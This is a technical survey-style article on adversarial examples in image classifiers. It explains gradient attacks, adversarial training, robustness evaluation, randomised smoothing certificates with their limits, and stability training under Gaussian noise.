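# Noise-robust classifiers and randomised ensembles as defences against adversarial examples

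## Adversarial examples, random noise and how robustness is measured

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning classifier get them wrong. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Two proposed defences use randomness. A noise-robust classifier gives the same answer when random noise is added to an image, and with additional techniques this robustness can also protect against deliberate changes. A randomised ensemble is a set of classifiers from which the defender picks one at random for each query, so an attacker cannot know in advance which one to target.

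An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and picks the class with the highest score. The classifiers in this field are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. Each adjustment uses the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Anyone who has a copy of the network can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is all that most attacks need.

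Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled every picture in a set of altered images "ostrich". Some changes also fooled other networks. Among their classifiers of handwritten digits, changes made for one model caused errors in another 2% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair. This range matters for ensembles because combining classifiers can help only when the same change does not fool them all.

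The attacker assumed here knows the whole network, including its weights. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) call this the white-box setting in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*. In black-box settings, the attacker sees only scores or labels. The white-box assumption is strong, but a defence that depends on keeping its weights secret fails if they leak. The attacker may change any part of the image, up to a maximum change called the perturbation budget, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label.

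### The size of a change

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has about 73,000 training images of digits, plus about 531,000 extra images that are easier to classify. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and most studies use a version with 1,000 classes.

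A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1, so that one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file is 1/255. A change to the image is then a list δ of 3,072 numbers, and two norms measure its size:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ₃₀₇₂|

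The ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, allows the attacker to change every pixel value by up to eight brightness steps at once.

An ℓ∞ bound on δ implies an ℓ2 bound. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in magnitude, the sum of squares is at most 3,072 ε², so the ℓ2 length is at most √3,072 · ε, or about 55.4 ε. This is 0.435 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255. Every change within the ℓ∞ budget therefore lies inside an ℓ2 ball of that radius, so a proof that covers the ball also covers the budget. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) use this step in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* to turn guarantees at radius 0.435 into guarantees at 2/255.

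The conversion does not work in reverse, because a change of ℓ2 length 0.435 may consist of a single value moving by 111 brightness steps. It is also wasteful, because the proof has to cover the whole ℓ2 ball, although the only changes within the ℓ∞ limit that reach the ball's edge are those that push all 3,072 values to that limit. Comparing results across norms can also mislead, since the usual ℓ2 benchmark budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only 2.3 brightness steps, while the ℓ∞ benchmark allows eight.

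### Projected gradient attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search of the year before with a single step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then move every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The projected gradient attack takes many smaller steps instead. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

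x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and α for the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. After some number of steps, the attacker checks whether the predicted label has changed and, if it has not, can start again from another random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

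min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch of training pictures, it runs a projected gradient attack on the current network, replaces the pictures with the altered ones, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

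Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step attacks at 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. By comparison, an ordinarily trained network on an early copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack, both at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 0.5 in ℓ2.

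Each attack step takes about as much computation as a training step, so using seven of them makes training take roughly eight times as much. Training against the one-step attack takes less, but Mądry and colleagues found that at this budget the network adapted only to that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step kind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports the same problem in a fast variant, which collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that took several times as much computation.

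### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. What a defender would like to know as well is the share it gets right under every change within the budget, and nobody can try every change. Two substitutes bracket the unknown figure. Robust accuracy is the share still right under the attacks that somebody actually ran. Certified accuracy is the share for which somebody has proved, at a stated confidence where the proof rests on sampling, that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. On a given test set, then,

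certified accuracy ≤ true figure ≤ robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy can only overestimate the true value, because an attack may fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much earlier evaluations had overestimated it. One common failure comes from rounding. When a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1, so the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero and the attack has no direction in which to move. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss built from ratios of score differences, which such scaling does not affect, and a rule that adjusts the step size during the attack.

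AutoAttack combines two attacks of this kind with two others, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. It gave a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper for 48 of 49 published networks without random components, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. The accuracy of the public version of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another network's fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. On that second network, the improved attack left 89.48% of the images correctly classified when it used the usual loss, and none when it used the new loss.

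AutoAttack has been the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard since *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Scores still depend on how the attack is run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence with unusual parts also needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

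A stronger attack cannot overturn a valid certificate, because the certificate already covers every change the attack is allowed to make. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two are close. Its reported robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was 96.38%, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. The network was also proven robust on 93.32% of the test images, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about 0.6 points. The gap is usually much wider for harder images, and a low certified accuracy may reflect a weak proof as much as a weak network. A certificate also applies only to the norm and budget it specifies, so it doesn't cover a rotated image or a change slightly over the limit.

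Attack-tested defences have improved considerably since 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench listed at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 points.

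### Why random noise is a weaker test

Random noise can change a picture far more than an attacker does and still do less harm. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the vulnerability of networks mainly to their nearly linear behaviour, and a linear example shows why the direction of each change matters so much. Suppose a classifier's answer depends on a weighted sum of the picture's 3,072 values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Shifting any one value by a small fixed amount moves the sum up or down by the same distance, which we can call one unit. If every value is shifted by that amount and a coin toss decides each direction, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically around √3,072, or 55 units. An attacker who matches each direction to the sign of the weight moves the sum by 3,072 units. If the picture is 300 units from the boundary between two classes,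 the random shifts will flip the answer less than once in ten million draws, while the attacker can flip it every time with shifts a tenth of the size.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the same gap in real but small networks. They added Gaussian noise to images of digits, drawing the shift of each pixel independently from a bell curve. In one network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, but adversarially chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen changes, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

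A network can classify almost every noisy copy of an image correctly and still misclassify an adversarial example much closer to the original. Accuracy under noise is easy to estimate from a few thousand random samples, whereas finding the worst perturbation within a given size limit is a hard search with no clear point at which to stop. This makes noise attractive to defenders. A smoothed classifier links accuracy under noise to adversarial robustness. It returns a network's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of the input, and that answer provably stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of the input.

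How can we train a network to classify inputs correctly under heavy noise? And given several such networks, when does choosing one at random or averaging them all protect better than using the best one alone?

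## How accuracy under noise becomes a guarantee, and where it stops

A network's error rate on noisy copies of an image indicates how close the image is to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. The relation is exact for a classifier with flat boundaries between classes and a fair approximation for many real networks. It explains why noise robustness alone protects so little. The same formula also gives a proven safe distance if the defender changes how the classifier answers.

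### The distance to the nearest error

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared two distances from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. One is the shortest distance, which equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the other is the distance in a random direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of pixel values. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10, as in the earlier linear example, and 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

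The proof also covers curved boundaries, if the curvature is small enough, and attackers with partial freedom. An attacker confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, but free to pick the worst direction inside it, needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is ten times as long, which may still be hard to see in a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In subspaces with between 1% and 25% of the dimensions, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. These measurements did not include a single random direction, where the condition on curvature is strictest. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived the same √d relation for fully random noise and found that their bounds accurately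 predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the error rate under noise and asked how near the closest error should be. Suppose the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single bell-curve draw with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, then

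distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. An error rate of 1% under noise of σ = 0.1 means the nearest error is at distance 0.233. On a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noise vector with this σ has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The classifier withstands 99% of random changes of that length but fails on a chosen change less than a twentieth as long. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector would have length 0.17, shorter than the distance to the nearest error.

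The nearest error can be far away only if the error rate under noise is very low. At σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of about three in ten million.

To see whether real networks follow the half-space formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then used a projected gradient attack to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

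For one photograph of a panda, the formula roughly predicts the distance to a particular wrong label, but not to the nearest error. Under noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to pick any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

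The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it concerns distances from noisy copies of the image, not from the clean one. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies fall in the error region, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the region's shape. The median distance to an error is largest when the error region is a half-space. All five networks were already close to this limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

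Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The resistant network seems to have learned to threshold the pixel values, which cancels small changes but doesn't help against large ones.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, also found that adversarial errors differ from ordinary test errors, using a controlled visual task with nearly unlimited training data. The ordinary errors clustered near the true border between classes, where people struggle too, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to the kind of images the task produces removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So adversarial examples are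 not simply ordinary mistakes found by a more thorough search.

Accuracy under noise is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy fell to 62.2%.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The smoothed classifier never relies on a single answer from the network. It takes any classifier f, called the base classifier, and returns

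g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

Researchers call this construction randomised smoothing. To change the answer, an attacker has to shift the whole cloud of noisy copies until another class wins the vote. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote changes little. Successive proofs have given tighter lower bounds on how far the attacker must move the input.

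*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a database query. The paper's system, PixelDP, applies the same idea to small changes in an image. A noise layer inside the network limits how much any change up to a set size can shift each class's average score. If the top class's lead is too large for those shifts to close, no change of that size or smaller can alter the answer.

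Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Shifting the image by δ creates a divergence of order α equal to α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) between the distributions of noisy copies of the original and shifted images. Classifying the copies cannot increase this divergence. Changing the winner of the vote requires a minimum divergence, which depends on the vote shares of the top two classes, so a shift too small to create that much divergence cannot change the winner.

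Both proofs give a smaller radius than the vote shares justify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If the base classifier returns the top class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB, then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

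R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or design. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it gives R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. For the same values, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 0.48.

With two classes, A and B, the proof requires finding the worst possible base classifier. The defender knows only that f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. After the attacker shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ. The worst classifier is the one that returns A least often on these shifted copies, among all those that return A with probability pA on the original copies.

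The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, supplies the answer. The worst classifier assigns B to the points that are most likely under the second cloud relative to the first, until it has used up the share 1 − pA of the first cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The B region is therefore a half-space with its flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With this classifier, the probability of A after the shift is

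Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(pA). This is the theorem's radius for two classes, since pB is then 1 − pA.

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter argument that works for any number of classes. They proved that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance the image moves. In the worst case, the leading class's value falls and a rival's rises, both at that rate, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. Closing a gap of Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) therefore takes a distance of at least R.

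The two-class radius has the same formula as Ford and colleagues' distance to the nearest error, with μ = 1 − pA. An attack succeeds at distance 0.233 on an ordinary network whose errors fill a half-space, but no attack within that distance can succeed on the smoothed classifier, whatever the shape of the error region. Smoothing a linear two-class classifier changes none of its answers, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

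The vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius, because for any longer shift there is a base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed answer would change. A particular network may be much safer than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, even though its certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

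A large radius requires a base classifier that correctly classifies nearly all noisy copies. Ordinary training does not produce one because it never includes noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images with the same σ they used for the vote. Li and colleagues used stability training instead.

### Predicting and certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so the defender estimates them by sampling. To predict a label, Cohen and colleagues' procedure runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. If the allowed error probability is 0.1%, the procedure predicts a label when the split is 70 to 30, because 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 1 time in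 10,000. It abstains at 60 to 40, because the tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 1 time in 18.

Certifying a radius takes two separate samples of noisy copies of the input. The first, of 100 copies, serves only to guess the top class. The second, usually of 100,000, gives a lower bound on pA by the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count. If that bound exceeds one half, the procedure uses it as pA, sets pB to 1 − pA, and reports the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise it abstains. In Cohen and colleagues' usual setting, the result is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

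Estimating pA from samples reduces the certified radius only slightly when the vote is moderately one-sided. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.55, compared with 0.58 if pA were known to be exactly 0.99. Large radii require far more samples, because even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius.

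| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in work adds less than the one before. A defender who wants a much larger radius has to raise σ, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade. The table lists each ℓ2 radius beside the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy there:

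| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by adversarially training the smoothed classifier.

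Certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Prediction with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly shorter than R cannot alter the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it can make the vote so close that the procedure abstains. In the example with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, a shift of length 0.5 can reduce the top class's share to 63%. A sample of 100 copies would often be too small to confirm that lead, but 1,000 would be enough. The defender can classify more copies whenever the vote is close, or certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a comfortable margin.

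*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces this computation by training a substitute for the certification step, which cuts that step from 1,950 runs of the network to one. Finding the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. However, the guarantee becomes marginal, meaning that it bounds the error rate over the whole population of inputs and no longer holds for each input separately. This is a serious weakness in security, where an attacker chooses which inputs to send, although the paper also tests the method's error rate under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers.

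*RRISE* (2026) also infers the radius with a substitute estimator. It contrasts this with two methods that still sample, but less. One uses fewer copies for easy images, and the other reuses information from related classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) stresses that although the theorem applies to any network, useful radii usually require retraining with noise, which lowers clean accuracy and prevents a defender from certifying an existing model as it is. Faster sampling would not remove this requirement.

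### From a certificate to security

The case for noise robustness as a security measure rests on the theorem and on five further premises:

1. The defender adds fresh noise to every query and takes a vote.
2. The certified ball contains every change within the attacker's budget.
3. Smoothing leaves enough room for every class.
4. The answer that stays constant is the right one.
5. The attacker makes only the kind of change that the budget describes.

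Noise has to be added when the classifier answers, because the theorem covers the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the base network. Li and colleagues do not claim that stability training alone gives adversarial robustness, and they cite an earlier defence that relied on noise during training and later proved ineffective. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the nearest error further from clean images on average, so training alone brings some benefit, but a stronger attack may remove it. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies.

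The protection holds even if the attacker knows the network and σ. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers directly by averaging the network's output over many noise draws and following the gradient of the average. They saw no noticeable gain beyond 128 draws. The certificate also covers this attack. However, the noise must be drawn after the image arrives, because an attacker who knew the exact draws could search for a change to the image that fools the classifier on those draws.

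The certified ℓ2 ball is a poor fit for ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for 2/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. At σ = 0.25, 95.9% of the noisy copies must agree to reach that radius. For the usual budget of 8/255, the radius is 1.74, and at the same σ all but about two copies in a trillion would have to agree. Proving that by sampling would take about four trillion copies. The defender could instead keep the 95.9% requirement and raise σ to 1.0, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white.

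Other noise distributions do not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a lower limit on the noise that any distribution needs if it is to protect every base classifier. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the variance in 99% of the pixel values must be at least proportional to

d · ε² · (1 − δ) / δ²

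where δ here stands for the gap between the top two classes' scores. The standard deviation must therefore grow like √d · ε, just as it does with Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, reached a matching result for noise drawn independently in each pixel value: at a fixed noise level, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d, and no such distribution improves substantially on the Gaussian's dependence on d.

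Even the ℓ2 radius is short compared with the noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues that covers any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero. With a small allowance for error in the estimated probabilities, the theorem limits the radius for inputs of dimension d to about 5/√d times the length of a typical noise vector, or about one eleventh of that length on CIFAR-10. The length of Gaussian noise grows like σ√d, so its limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension. The limit shrinks as d grows only if the length of the noise stays fixed.

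Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and reduces the noise to a quarter, so the large image at σ = 1.0 is at least as readable as the small one at σ = 0.25. Its certified ℓ2 radius can be four times as large, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in √d and leaves the ℓ∞ budget unchanged. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the guarantee, but the theorems still limit the budget to a small fraction of the noise at which the image remains readable. With Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, covering an ℓ∞ budget of even 2/255 through an ℓ2 ball requires a radius of 3.04, where certified accuracy is about 12%.

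Smoothing can also remove a class altogether. In one of Cohen and colleagues' constructions, the input is a single number, and the base classifier returns one class inside an interval and another everywhere else. If the interval is narrower than about 1.35σ, most noisy copies fall outside it even when the input is at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class.

The effect can be severe in high dimensions. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 13 in the space of CIFAR-10 images and another class fills the rest. At the centre of the ball, the base classifier resists every change of length up to 13, far more than any real network does. Noise of σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, so fewer than one noisy copy in a million stays inside the ball, and the smoothed classifier gives the outer class with near certainty. Training with noise works against this by teaching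 the network to extend each class over its own noisy copies. Certified accuracy counts any remaining losses as errors, but because it is an average over the test set, it can hide a class that has lost much more accuracy than the others.

A certificate proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain radius of the input, not that the answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius certified for the wrong class around the altered image. An adversarial example can therefore have a valid certificate, and a user who takes "certified" to mean "correct" would trust it.

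A defender can still use the certificate to rule out some attacks. If a received image's certified radius is larger than the attacker's perturbation limit, the unaltered original lies inside the ball of that radius and would have received the same answer. Up to the stated confidence, no attack within that limit changed the answer, though the classifier may have misjudged the original as well. An attacker who wants a wrong answer with a large certified radius must also change the image more. If the original has a correct answer certified to radius R and the altered image has a wrong one certified to R′, the two balls cannot overlap, so the images must be at least R + R′ apart.

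Attackers need not stay inside the ball. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the whole photograph, alters each colour value by a third of one brightness step. Many changes that a person would barely notice or would dismiss as poor image quality are much larger than this radius allows.

Noise training can make a network worse at handling such changes. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with severely reduced contrast. The ordinary network classified 85.7% correctly, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with noise of up to σ = 0.1 classified 19.4% correctly. Their noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% on heavily noised images but 10% on a published, JPEG-compressed version of the same test.

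Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users may expect more from the word "guaranteed" than a certificate provides, and that this expectation is itself a security risk. They add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. The survey in *RRISE* notes that researchers have extended smoothing to other norms and to some image transformations. These extensions answer part of the complaint, but each still covers only the family of changes the defender specified in advance.

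## Training for stability under Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues explain geometrically why a network trained only on clean photographs is an unreliable base classifier. In thousands of dimensions, almost no Gaussian noise falls near the centre of its distribution, so at moderately high σ noisy and clean photographs form practically separate sets.

Researchers first tried two remedies. Gaussian augmentation adds noise to each training image and trains the network on the noisy copy with the true label. Stability training keeps the classification loss on the clean image and also penalises differences between the network's outputs for that image and for a noisy copy.

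### The two losses

Let F(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x, F_y(x) the probability of the correct class y, and η a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For one image and one draw, the losses are

Gaussian augmentation: −ln F_y(x + η)

Stability training: −ln F_y(x) + λ · [ −Σⱼ Fⱼ(x) · ln Fⱼ(x + η) ]

The expression in square brackets is the stability penalty, a cross-entropy between the two outputs, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a network with three classes gives these made-up probabilities for a picture of a cat:

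| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Noisy copy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The Gaussian augmentation loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. In stability training, the labelled term is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and the penalty is

−(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64 + 0.14 + 0.23 = 1.01

With λ = 2, the total is 2.38. If the picture had shown a dog, the augmentation loss would be 0.69 and the labelled term 1.61, but the penalty would still be 1.01 because it does not depend on the correct class y. The penalty can therefore be computed on images without labels. Carmon and colleagues later combined it with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a trained classifier assigns to unlabelled images.

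If the noisy output matched the clean one exactly, the penalty would fall only to 0.80, which is the entropy of the clean output. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes, so it shrinks only as the network becomes more confident. If both outputs were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty would be 0.11. Minimising the penalty therefore makes the network more confident as well as more consistent.

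The penalty is useless without the labelled term, because a network that answers "cat" with complete certainty for every picture has a penalty of zero.

### From compressed photographs to adversarial examples

Stability training began as a way to make neural networks less sensitive to ordinary image processing. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, noticed that JPEG compression, resizing and cropping could change a network's output even when a person saw no difference. Between two neighbouring video frames that looked identical, the probability the network gave to "fox" rose from 27% to 63%.

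They used Gaussian noise as a general-purpose substitute for these distortions, because training against one kind of distortion did not protect against the others. Plain augmentation with this noise lowered the network's score on its original task, judging which images look alike, from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. So they kept the labelled loss on clean images and used the noisy copies only in the penalty, which raised the score on unaltered images slightly, to 7,368.

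Zheng and colleagues first trained an ImageNet classifier in the ordinary way, then applied the penalty while adjusting only its final layers. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 77.9% on the original photographs and from 61.1% to 67.9% on heavily compressed copies. They did not add noise at test time or test the classifier against deliberate attacks.

Li and colleagues combined the same penalty with a vote over noisy copies at test time. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with seven convolutional layers and used noise with σ = 100/255 (about 0.39). They compared their method with a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, which trains the network to improve a computed bound on the damage any allowed change can do. Wong and colleagues also offered a cascade, a sequence of such networks.

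| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified at ℓ2 radius 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, one network | 61.2% | 53.0% | 88.2% | 43.5% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 68.8% | 58.7% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Stability training with test-time noise | 80.5% | 65.6% | 98.9% | 69.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' classifier certified more images than the cascade and made fewer errors on clean ones. On MNIST, the cascade certified more images but made far more errors on clean ones. The CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 is small. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. Certifying against an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 would require a radius about three times as large.

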